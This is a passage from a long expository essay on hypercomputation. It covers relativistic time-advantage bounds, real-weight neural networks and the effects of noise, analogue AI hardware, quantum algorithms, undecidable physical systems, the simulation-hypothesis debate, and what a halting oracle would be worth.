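where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the acceleration of Earth's gravity it is only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ K. But if the observer cannot survive above some temperature T, the acceleration cannot exceed 2πckT/ħ, and x cannot exceed πkTτ/ħ. Since sinh(x)/x is never more than eˣ,

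ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

Each increase of 1 in ln α, called an e-fold, multiplies the time advantage by about 2.718. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bound allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ e-folds a second. Reaching that temperature takes an acceleration of about 7 × 10²² m/s², more than 10²¹ times Earth's gravity.

The bound is far looser than any practical limit. In a trillionth of a second at this acceleration, the observer would give the computer about 5 × 10³¹ years to run. But a one-kilogram observer would by then need the energy equivalent of 10¹⁰⁷ kilograms of mass, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter.

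### Curved spacetimes

Borsten and Kim found similar or tighter limits in other spacetimes, though for different reasons.

In a universe where space closes on itself like the surface of a cylinder, the observer could return to the computer without accelerating, and so would encounter no Unruh radiation. But the Casimir effect gives the vacuum in a closed space a small energy, which a fast-moving observer would experience as much more intense. If the observer can withstand only a limited intensity, the time advantage has a fixed limit.

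De Sitter space, which our universe may come to resemble as its expansion accelerates, also has a fixed limit over long periods. With the currently measured expansion, this limit would be around 10³² for an observer who can survive 300 K.

In anti-de Sitter space, the computer has to accelerate and so experiences a constant temperature. Particles with enough energy to destroy it are extremely rare at that temperature, but given infinite time, one would almost certainly hit it. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, which leads to a bound of the same form as in flat space.

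The bound is less secure for a rotating black hole. Someone could stop the hole from evaporating by surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature. That radiation would eventually destroy the computer, so the time advantage would be finite, but an observer who fell in fast enough could still exceed the bound on a single trip. Borsten and Kim apply the bound only to the average over a long time, so to violate it the observer would have to cross the inner horizon and make another such trip elsewhere. They rely on the no-transmission principle to rule this out. This principle, proposed by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up.

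A black hole that rotates as fast as possible has a temperature of zero, so radiation need not destroy the computer. The argument then depends entirely on the no-transmission principle, which is unproven, though mathematical results on the instability of inner horizons support it. If the principle is correct, the original halting test also fails, because the observer burns up before the absence of a signal can show that the program never halts.

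### Observers made of information

Borsten and Kim assume that the observer and computer are physical bodies, and explicitly exclude an observer made purely of information. If a machine could scan a mind and transmit it as light to a distant receiver, no proper time would pass for the mind in transit, and the time advantage would be infinite.

A superintelligence that is a program could get the same benefit without travelling. Its operators could pause it, run another computer for a thousand years, and then restart it with the result. No time would have passed for the program, so its time advantage would be infinite, but the other computer would have completed only finitely many steps. That computer would need infinite proper time to solve the halting problem.

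### What a finite speed-up can do

A speed-up near the flat-space bound would make many hard problems practical to solve. Testing all 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings of a logical formula with 300 variables, at 10¹⁸ settings a second, would take the computer about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years. At the 300 K limit, the observer would wait less than two trillionths of a second. The computer would also need enough memory, but this search requires very little.

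The halting problem would remain undecidable. If the observer waits for a fixed time, the computer completes at most a finite number of steps, N. If no halting signal arrives, the observer learns only that the program has not stopped within N steps, which an ordinary Turing machine could also establish, given more time. In one second at 300 K, the speed-up could reach a number with about 54 trillion digits, but the record six-state busy beaver would still be running.

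Waiting longer for longer programs would not solve the problem either. A rule for calculating long enough waits would also give an upper bound on every busy beaver number, and no computable rule does that.

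## Machines that need infinite precision

A computer near a black hole would solve the halting problem by completing infinitely many steps. Other proposed hypercomputers need only finitely many steps for each answer, but they calculate with exact real numbers with infinitely many digits. The best-known example is a neural network that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described in the 1990s. If one of its weights has the right digits, the network can decide which programs stop. But someone would have to know those digits in advance, and even slight noise would erase almost all of them.

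### Networks with real weights

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, describe a network with a fixed number of units, each of which holds a number between 0 and 1. The network is recurrent, meaning that the units' values feed back into the network at the next step. Unit i changes its value x according to the rule

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ),

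where the u's are incoming bits and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, and leaves other numbers alone. The network reads its input one bit at a time and gives its answer as a bit.

Its power depends on what kind of numbers the weights are.

| Weights | Problems it can decide | Problems it can decide in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
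| Whole numbers | Those a finite automaton can decide | The same |
| Fractions | Those a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Exact real numbers | All yes-or-no problems | P/poly |

A neural network with whole-number weights is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, because each unit is always at 0 or 1. With fractional weights, a unit can store a whole tape as the digits of its value. Siegelmann (2003) reports in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* that 886 units are enough for a universal Turing machine. A network with real-number weights can compute things that no Turing machine can, even if only one of its weights is irrational.

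### Reading answers from a weight

Suppose we number all programs and write a network's weight w in base 4, where the first digit after the point counts quarters, the second sixteenths, and so on. Let digit n be 3 if program n stops and 1 if it runs forever. The network can then determine whether program n stops by reading digit n of w.

1. Calculate b = σ(4w − 2). This is 1 if the first digit is 3, and 0 if the first digit is 1.
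2. Replace w with 4w − 2b − 1. This removes the first digit and moves all the others one place to the left.
3. Repeat until digit n comes to the front, and output b.

Without the digits 0 and 2, a number that starts with 1 is at most 1/2 and a number that starts with 3 is at least 5/6. Because of this gap, the network never has to distinguish two nearly equal values. Siegelmann and Sontag use the same idea with the even digits in base 9.

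If w starts 0.3113 in base 4, programs 1 and 4 stop and programs 2 and 3 run forever. In decimal, w could be about 0.842. Starting from exactly 0.842, the network goes through the values 0.842, 0.368, 0.472 and 0.888, and correctly outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1. The next value is 0.552, for which the first step gives 0.208. That is neither 0 nor 1, so three decimal places give only four answers here.

Each reading multiplies any error in w by 4, so reading k answers requires an error below about 4⁻ᵏ. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and a weight that accurate would hold about 30 answers. If the weight were stored as the length of a metre-long rod, the 58th answer would depend on differences smaller than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing the digits of Omega instead would cover far more programs, but the network would then take as incomputably long to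 produce answers as any other machine that uses those digits.

Whoever sets the weight must already know the answers its digits encode, so precision alone would not be enough. One digit, for example, records whether Antihydra stops, and no program can print all the digits. A weight such as π/4 also has endless digits, but a program can calculate them, so an ordinary computer can simulate a network that uses it.

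### What "advice" means

Reading the kth digit of a weight takes about k steps. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, so if the digits list the answer for every input, finding one answer can take exponential time. Given that much time, a network with the right weight can decide any yes-or-no problem. In polynomial time, it can use only a polynomial number of digits, so different inputs have to share them.

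Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced a way to describe this sharing in 1982. They gave a Turing machine an extra string, called advice, along with its input. Siegelmann explains the idea by imagining an adviser who knows everything. If the adviser could send a different bit for each input, that bit could be the answer, so the adviser has to send the same advice for all inputs of the same length. P/poly is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. For example, the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs of 100 bits might have to share 10,000 bits of advice.

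P/poly includes some undecidable problems. One is to decide, given a row of n 1s, whether program n stops. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough. The halting problem in its usual form is not in P/poly. If it were, every decidable problem would be too, and some are not. A network with the right weight can still decide the usual form, but it needs exponential time.

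Siegelmann and Sontag show that the networks match P/poly exactly by converting advice into a weight and vice versa. In the first direction, the digits of one weight describe a circuit of logic gates for each input length. A network of roughly 1,000 units finds the circuit for its input's length and simulates it. In the other direction, each step multiplies an error by at most a constant, so a small enough rounding error has no effect on the first T steps. The number of bits that matter is proportional to T, and those bits can serve as advice. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tightens the correspondence by relating the digits of the weights to the advice, and the running time to the advice's length.

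Even exact weights would probably not make hard search problems easy. If these networks could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

### Davis's objection and Siegelmann's reply

Martin Davis, who gave the halting problem its familiar form, thought Siegelmann's claim to have gone beyond Turing's limit was misleading. Davis (2002) argued in *Precision and Turing-computability* that the weights are in effect inputs, so "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs, not an astounding feat".

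He was replying to José Félix Costa, who had pointed out that the network's input strings are finite and ordinary, and that the interesting result is the match with P/poly. Both can be right, because the match is a theorem about complexity but gives no reason to think that anyone could build a machine to decide halting. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a page about Siegelmann's research, says that the model can solve the halting problem, which is true only if one of the weights already contains the solution.

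Siegelmann's 2003 article defends exact constants, though it does not mention Davis. She argues that the planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. An analogue machine might likewise depend on constants nobody knows. She adds that the network never needs infinitely many digits at once, because the first q steps depend only on a number of digits proportional to q.

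The comparison with the planets makes it plausible that nature contains non-computable constants, but by Sacks's theorem a constant chosen at random would almost certainly not help decide halting. Siegelmann's point about digits also supports Davis. If each finite run depends on only finitely many digits of the weight, a network with a suitable fraction as its weight would behave identically during that run, so no experiment could show that the weight was non-computable. Davis makes a similar point in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*.

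Siegelmann also suggests that a network could learn the digits as it runs, which would let adaptive networks surpass static digital machines. She and Jérémie Cabessa later proved that networks whose weights change over time can exceed Turing machines even if every weight is a fraction. But *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that neither the network nor feedback from its surroundings produces these changes. They are supplied as a ready-made sequence of increasingly precise numbers, which is another form of advice. In ordinary training, by contrast, a program calculates new weights from a finite set of data, so another program could calculate the same weights from that data.

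### What noise does to the extra power

Even if someone supplied the right weight, the network's units would have to be free of noise. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied networks in which noise slightly disturbs every value at every step. They required only that the final answer be right with probability above one half by a fixed margin. For any reasonable type of noise, however weak, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, even with exact real weights and unlimited time. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but not whether a string of arbitrary length contains equally many 0s and 1s, because the difference it would have to track can grow without limit.

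Noise turns each exact state of the network into a probability distribution over possible states. Two distributions that are almost the same lead to almost the same answers. Because the units' values stay within fixed limits, only finitely many distributions can differ enough from one another to matter. A finite automaton with enough states can therefore imitate the network.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and so is usually small but occasionally large, is worse. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with this noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At each step, there is a small chance, at least c, that the noise moves the network to a state unrelated to its history. After r steps, the first symbol has at most (1 − c)ʳ of its original influence. If c is 0.01, at most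 about one part in 23,000 remains after 1,000 steps. For long strings, the network's answer can therefore depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols.

Digital computers also have noisy parts, but each logic gate pushes its output back towards a clear 0 or 1, so small errors do not build up. Large errors are so rare that a computer can hold a bit for years, although it too would eventually lose the bit if it ran forever. A network that reads ever deeper digits of a weight cannot correct errors this way, because the correction would also remove the small differences that encode those digits.

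Siegelmann accepts that continuous noise can reduce a network to this level. Her positive results on unreliable networks concern units that behave like tossed coins. If such a network has fractions as weights, it can exceed Turing machines, but only if the coin's bias is non-computable.

### Analogue computers for AI

These results matter in practice because engineers are developing analogue hardware to run neural networks. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the hardware and the theory behind it. An analogue computer represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. In 1941, Claude Shannon published a mathematical model of an analogue computer made of adders, multipliers, integrators and sources of constant values. Connected together, these parts solve differential equations built from polynomials.

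Ulmann and colleagues report that Shannon's machines and Turing machines can compute the same functions of a real number on a bounded range, if computing a function means approximating its value to any required accuracy. Shannon's machines need only fractions as constants. In their view, the extra power of networks with exact real weights, like that of a wave equation with a non-computable solution, is an "artifact of unphysical idealizations". That extra power disappears when the calculation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances.

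The equivalence between analogue machines and Turing machines allows precision to improve as calculations become longer. It is consistent with Maass and Orponen's theorem that noisy analogue machines are weaker than Turing machines, because the theorem fixes the noise level and then allows inputs of any length. Ulmann and colleagues cite a recent proof that the memory a Turing machine uses corresponds to the precision an analogue machine has to maintain. An analogue machine with a fixed level of noise is therefore like a computer with a fixed amount of memory.

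Any analogue computer can seem faster if its integrators run faster, so theorists measure the length of the path its values trace out instead of the time it takes. By that measure, a problem is in P if and only if an analogue machine can solve it along a path of polynomial length.

One design for AI hardware stores a network's weights as electrical conductances in a grid of memory cells. Voltages applied to the grid produce currents proportional to the conductances, and the currents add up along each wire, so the grid multiplies a matrix by a vector in a single operation. This avoids moving the weights between memory and processor. The potential saving is large because running trained models can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost of machine learning at scale.

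The weights in such hardware are far from exact. Designers may use only 16 distinguishable levels per cell, or four bits. Cells also differ from one another, and their conductances drift over time. Copying a trained network onto a chip therefore reduces its accuracy, and engineers may have to retrain it there. Analogue hardware could make AI systems much cheaper to run, but it will not give them the computational power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks.

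### Quantum computers

Quantum computers also involve continuous quantities. The state of n qubits consists of 2ⁿ complex numbers called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each measurement result. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and showed that it computes the same functions as a Turing machine. *Hypercomputation*, in Communications of the ACM, also notes this equivalence.

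An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping a list of all the amplitudes, updating it after each operation, and calculating the probability of each answer to any desired accuracy. For 50 qubits the list has about 10¹⁵ entries, and for 300 it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The simulation may be too slow to be practical, but a Turing machine can still carry it out. This argument assumes that the operations involve only computable numbers. An operation with a non-computable setting would have the same effect as a coin with a non-computable bias, and someone would again have to supply that setting.

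The speed advantage of quantum computers depends on the problem. Shor's algorithm for finding prime factors appears to be enormously faster than anything an ordinary computer can do, although nobody has proved that ordinary computers lack an equally fast method. The advantage is much smaller for searching possibilities with no useful structure. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in about √N steps, and other researchers proved that no quantum method can do substantially better. For a logical formula with 300 variables, this reduces 2 × 10⁹⁰ trials to about 10⁴⁵. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the search would still take more than 10¹⁹ years.

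### Kieu's quantum algorithm

In 2001 the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum process that he believed could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no program can do this. For any program, one can write an equation that has a solution if and only if the program stops. A machine that solved Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore also solve the halting problem.

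Kieu's version of the problem allows only non-negative integer solutions, which makes it no easier.

1. Move all the terms of the equation to one side, giving a polynomial D that equals zero at every solution.
2. Represent each unknown by an oscillator, a quantum system that can hold any whole number of units of energy.
3. Design a physical system whose energy is D² when the oscillators hold a given set of numbers. Its lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and above zero if it does not.
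4. Start with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and slowly change it into the designed one. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, a slow enough change leaves the system very probably in its lowest-energy state.
5. Measure the numbers in the oscillators and substitute them into D. If the result is zero, the equation has a solution. If it is not zero, and the system really was in its lowest-energy state, the equation has none.

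A positive answer is easy to check, but a negative one is reliable only if the change was slow enough. The required time depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one up, and no program can calculate a safe time for every equation. Kieu therefore proposed repeating the experiment at ever slower speeds until one result has a probability above one half, and taking that result to be the lowest-energy state.

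Warren Smith refuted this test in 2006 by constructing small quantum systems in which a different state becomes the most probable by a wide margin. An operator who relied on the test could conclude that an equation had no solution when it had one. Amit Hagar and Alexandre Korolev also objected that, without a reliable test, the operator cannot know when to stop. There is also a general reason to doubt that a better test exists. If an ordinary computer can simulate each run closely enough, it can apply the same test to the simulation and so decide a problem that, by Matiyasevich's theorem, no ordinary computer can decide.

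The oscillators would also need unlimited energy. Mathematicians found a solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 only in 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits. Across all equations, the smallest solutions grow faster than any computable function, as busy beaver numbers do. With limited energy, the oscillators could represent only finitely many candidate solutions, and an ordinary computer could check them all. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, observes that proposed hypercomputers rely either on a hidden infinity of this kind or on an oracle whose workings nobody explains. He accepts that finding such a flaw in each proposal does not prove that every future proposal will have one.

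### From quantum computers to superintelligence

Some writers on AI have expected quantum computers to help bring about superintelligence. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, reject the version of this idea that relies on hypercomputation, mainly because a finite region of space can store only finite information and measurement can extract only part of the information that describes a quantum state.

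Standard results in physics support both reasons. A bound that Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 limits a one-kilogram object with a radius of 10 centimetres to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, so no such object could hold a weight with endless digits. Qubits don't offer a way round the limit, even though their amplitudes are real numbers, because Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring n qubits can recover at most n bits of stored information.

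Grabowska and Gunia also argue that quantum technology shows no clear path to superintelligence of any kind. They consider whether it might speed up existing AI algorithms or reproduce a mind that depends on quantum effects. They find no evidence that those algorithms are close to general intelligence, or that intelligence needs quantum effects.

This wider conclusion is less secure than their case against hypercomputation. A superintelligence only has to outperform human experts, so it does not need to compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. For instance, faster simulation of molecules could make an AI system a better chemist without making any new function computable. The theory of computation could not show how close AI algorithms were to general intelligence in 2024, because that was a question about their performance.

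## Whether nature contains non-computable processes, and what one would be worth

Nobody would have to engineer a hypercomputer from scratch if nature already contained a process that no Turing machine could reproduce. Most of the physics theorems that seem to describe such processes prove only that no program can answer every question of a certain kind about a physical system. Questions about a system can be undecidable even if a program can calculate everything the system does, as is the case for a universal Turing machine.

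Undecidable questions are common in physics because many simple systems can act as universal computers. Wolpert and Korbel mention Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and repeatedly update based on their own value and their neighbours'. If the row is endless, it can carry out any computation. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews results from the 1980s onwards, emphasising recent work connected to quantum information.

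### A material with an undecidable property

The best-known of these results concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a quantum system's lowest energy and its next lowest. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no program can always tell from a description of a material's interactions whether the material has a gap.

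The models are square grids of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours, under the same rules everywhere. A model is gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap between that energy and the next stays above some fixed size however large the grid becomes. It is gapless if the energies just above the lowest one merge into a continuous range as the grid grows. The models are constructed so that whether they are gapped depends on whether a program stops.

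1. Let a number n stand for a program and its input. Write the digits of n into the strengths of the interactions, where a quantum procedure called phase estimation can read them.
2. Choose the interactions so that the ground state contains the whole history of a universal Turing machine running on n, with all its steps in superposition. This idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman.
3. Add a small energy cost to any history in which the machine stops.
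4. Repeat the history across the grid, because the cost of a single one fades as the grid grows. Cubitt and colleagues used tiles that fit together only in a pattern of ever larger squares, and placed a copy of the history along one edge of each square. If the machine stops, the number of copies long enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total cost.
5. Combine this system with a known gapless one, so that the gapless behaviour appears only when the cost is absent.

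The material has a gap of at least 1 in the model's units if the machine stops on n, and is gapless if the machine runs forever. A program that decided which materials have gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

But measuring a piece of the material would not solve it. The theorem is about an infinite grid, and the energy of a finite sample depends only on the histories that fit inside it. A measurement could reveal at most whether the program stops within a limited number of steps. Given enough time, an ordinary computer could calculate the same energy levels from the sample's description. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a growing sample can look gapless until it reaches some threshold size, when a gap suddenly appears. No program can calculate that threshold for every model, so physicists cannot always extrapolate safely from small samples to large ones.

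The models are also highly artificial, as Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge, and at least one is fragile. Later work extended the theorem from grids to chains of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small change makes the chain version decidable. In that model, special marker particles divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. A small energy bonus encourages the segments to form, but for a segment of w particles the bonus is at most 1/2^(2ʷ). The paper adds a small energy penalty for each marker. Even a penalty of 10⁻¹⁸ outweighs the bonus for segments of six or more particles. Long computations then no longer affect the gap, and a program can decide whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length.

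This result concerns one kind of disturbance to one family of models. The chain model's designers had argued that the undecidability would survive small changes to some of the model's other terms. But no real material could keep the marker penalty at exactly zero.

### Fluids that compute

Some questions about fluids are also undecidable. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) designed a steady flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid that can simulate any Turing machine. The starting point of a fluid particle encodes a program and its input, and the particle reaches a certain region only if the program stops. So no program can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach that region, although a program can calculate where the particle will be at any given time.

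The flow fills a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space with no edge. In *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas describe similar flows in ordinary space, but acknowledge that these are unphysical because they have infinite energy. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends the approach to the equations for fluids with friction. Such constructions store the tape's symbols as successive digits of the particle's position, so a long tape requires extremely fine distinctions between positions. The random motion of molecules in a real fluid would erase these distinctions, as noise does in a network with exact weights.

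### A wave with a non-computable height

The spectral gap and fluid particle problems involve infinite systems or unlimited time. But in 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave in three-dimensional space can start from rest with a computable shape and, one unit of time later, have a height at some point that no program can calculate.

*Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) explains the result through a general theorem of Pour-El and Richards. Under a mild condition, a linear operation turns every computable input into a computable output only if small changes to the input always cause small changes to the output. Waves can fail this test because their later height depends on their initial slope as well as their initial height, and a very low ripple can still be steep.

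A simplified example shows how this can encode the halting problem. It uses a wave that is the same in every direction around a central point and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. Every program has a number, and each program that stops adds a ripple at distance 1 from the centre. If program n stops after s steps, its ripple is about 2⁻ˢ wide and at most 4⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ˢ high. At distance exactly 1, the ripple has height 0 and slope 4⁻ⁿ.

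A program can calculate the height of this initial wave anywhere, to any accuracy. To find it to within 2⁻ᵏ, the program runs the first k programs for k steps each and adds up the ripples of those that have stopped. The ripples it misses are too low to matter. But the wave focuses as it moves inwards. For a wave that starts from rest, the height at the centre after one unit of time equals the initial height at distance 1 plus the initial slope there. Here, that total is the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over every program n that stops. In base 4, digit n of the sum is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it does not, so no program can calculate the sum.

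This wave can be described completely without knowing which programs stop, unlike the weight in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, but it is difficult to make. An engineer who had run the programs for k steps could add only the ripples found so far, and would then learn nothing new from the height at the centre. If the unit of distance were a metre, the ripple for a program that stopped after 116 steps would also be narrower than the Planck length.

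The result also depends on how we measure error. The initial wave is computable if an approximation only has to get the heights nearly right. If it also has to get the slopes nearly right, the initial wave is already non-computable, so the later wave is unsurprisingly non-computable too. If we measure error by the energy of the difference between two waves, both the initial and the later wave are computable. The height at the exact centre is still non-computable, but any real detector has some width and would respond to an average over a small region, which a program can calculate. Avigad and Brattka report that Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved the wave equation computable in physically realistic settings, which makes a computer based on Pour-El and Richards's wave implausible.

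Simulation software might still have to deal with the mathematical problem. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, proved that no program can reliably warn its user that a wave equation has a non-computable solution. They relate this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's question of whether a machine can recognise a problem that only a human can solve. Their theorem shows that machines cannot detect these cases, but it provides no evidence that people can.

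### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that, because of undecidability, the universe cannot be fully algorithmic and therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

1. A complete theory of physics would consist of a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules of inference, from which even space and time would follow.
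2. The theory would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements in its language would have no proof.
3. Some of these unprovable truths would be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
4. A complete account of nature therefore needs something more. Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate", which identifies true statements without following any algorithm, and suggest that it is part of nature.
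5. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it would leave out whatever the truth predicate contributes.

They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

In a December 2025 reply, *Provability vs. Execution*, Evan Redden objects that the argument confuses proving statements about a system with running it. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. No program can decide for every pattern whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can still work out each generation from the one before without answering this question. Redden argues that undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an undecidable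 problem to get from one state to the next.

This objection defeats the argument as it stands. A large enough pattern in the Game of Life could contain a computer that searches for proofs. Starting from the rules of its own world, that computer could derive Gödel's theorem and repeat the five steps. It would wrongly conclude that its world was not algorithmic.

The physical examples do not complete the argument. Faizal and colleagues cite the undecidable spectral gap as support for their truth predicate, but a program can calculate the energy levels of any finite sample. They do not show that the state of a black hole corresponds to an unprovable statement. If a black hole has only finitely many possible states, as Bekenstein's bound suggests, a simulation could start in one of them. The paper also appeals to the disputed view of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding goes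 beyond computation.

They also misstate Chaitin's theorem, one of the theorems they rely on. The theorem puts a limit on how complex a theory can prove any particular string to be. They write that it makes every sentence above a certain complexity undecidable, but if r is a random number with a million digits, the sentence "r = r" is about as complex as r and has a one-line proof.

Redden's reply also has a weak point. He writes that nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but whether that thesis holds for physics is the question in dispute. His main objection does not depend on this remark, and it does not rule out non-computable processes in nature. Faizal and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer.

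### Recognising a halting decider

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has found a non-computable process and built it into a sealed box. Anyone can enter a program, and the box prints "stops" or "runs forever". Checking whether the box is always right would be surprisingly hard.

If the box prints "stops", we can check by running the program, provided that it stops soon enough. The record six-state busy beaver runs too long for anyone to check this way. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that a faster check exists in theory. Two devices with unlimited computing power that share entangled particles but cannot communicate could quickly convince a suspicious examiner that a program stops, however long it runs. The same theorem implies that no such check exists for "runs forever".

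If the box says that a program runs forever, running the program can show that the answer is wrong, but never that it is right. Sometimes a mathematician can prove that the program never stops, but a Turing machine that searched through all possible proofs from the same axioms would eventually find that proof too. A Turing machine could therefore have reached every answer that we can confirm, whether by running the program or by proof. A long series of confirmed answers would show that the box was extraordinarily fast or well informed, but not that it was a hypercomputer.

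Any finite record of the box's answers also fits some computable rule. A participant in *Can somebody explain this to me?*, an online forum discussion of hypercomputation, concludes that it would take infinitely many questions to distinguish a real halting oracle from "a rock with stuff scribbled on it". Another participant replies that the same objection would apply to ordinary computation. A pocket calculator has only added finitely many pairs of numbers, so its record does not prove that it computes addition. We trust it because we understand its circuits. To trust the box likewise, we would need a well-tested physical theory that explained how it worked.

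The discussion also includes a useful list of four assumptions that together rule out such a theory:

- The laws of physics are computable.
- They cover everything that happens.
- The state of the universe at one moment determines its state at every other.
- Data of finite precision about one moment are enough to predict the rest accurately.

If all four assumptions hold, a Turing machine could simulate the box and print the same answers, so the box cannot decide halting. Anyone who proposes a hypercomputer therefore has to reject at least one assumption. The black-hole computer conflicts with the third, and networks with exact real weights conflict with the fourth. Rejecting an assumption is not enough, though, since true randomness also conflicts with the third but does not help to decide halting.

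An agent that uses Solomonoff induction could never come to believe in the hypercomputing box, because this idealised method of prediction considers only computable explanations, giving more weight to shorter ones. Its defenders don't see this as a problem because they expect nobody will ever have evidence of hypercomputation. Critics reply that if such a device did exist, the agent would have to keep lengthening its explanation to account for each new observation.

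That objection is stronger for random bits than for halting answers. Reproducing a million random bits takes a program of about a million bits. But a short program can reproduce the halting answers for a million programs if it is given the number that halt, which takes only about 20 bits to write down. An ideal agent with unlimited time would therefore learn to predict most of the answers, and the number of mistakes it made would grow only as the logarithm of the number of answers. It would never accept that the box was non-computable, but it could notice that the answers kept proving correct and use them.

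### What an oracle would be worth

If the box really were a halting oracle, one question would settle Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but that proves nothing about larger numbers. A user could enter the 25-state machine that stops only if it finds an exception. If the box printed "runs forever", the conjecture would be true.

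If the box prints "stops", an exception exists, and further questions can locate it. We can ask whether there is an exception below some number N by giving the box a program that checks every even number below N, stops if it finds an exception and otherwise loops forever. Doubling N until the box prints "stops" and then repeatedly halving the range would find a 100-digit exception in about 660 questions, while testing every even number up to that size would be hopeless.

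The same technique works for problems that are decidable but impractical. To find a setting of the variables that makes a logical formula true, we first ask whether one exists. If one does, we set the first variable to true and ask whether a solution remains. If none remains, we set that variable to false. We then repeat this step for each remaining variable.

| Search | Possibilities | Questions for the box |
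|---|---|---|
| A setting that makes a formula with 300 variables true | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | at most 301 |
| A 128-bit encryption key, given enough messages in plain and encrypted form | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| A proof of up to 10,000 characters, with 64 possible symbols | about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² | about 60,000 |

More generally, we could use the box to get the output of any program that stops, with one question per bit, however long the program would take to run. Much of the box's practical value would therefore come from its speed. A Turing machine could eventually solve all three problems in the table, so a very fast device that handled only bounded searches would be just as useful for them.

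The box would also provide answers that no amount of ordinary computing could guarantee. It could determine whether the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory ever finds one. It could also identify the six-state busy beaver champion, because whether one machine runs longer than another is itself a halting question. A program can run both machines and stop only if the second stops while the first is still running.

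Some of these answers would come without reasons. If the box reported that Goldbach's conjecture was true, mathematicians could ask it for a proof of up to a million characters. If no such proof existed, they would have to take the answer on trust, again without knowing whether the box was reliable. The box also couldn't supply missing facts about the world. It could work out what a model of a molecule implies, but not whether the model is accurate.

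### Questions beyond the oracle

Even some famous questions in arithmetic do not reduce to a single halting question the way Goldbach's conjecture does. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A program that searches for such pairs runs forever whether or not the conjecture is true, because it either keeps finding more pairs or keeps looking after the last one. Asking the box whether this program halts would therefore not settle the conjecture.

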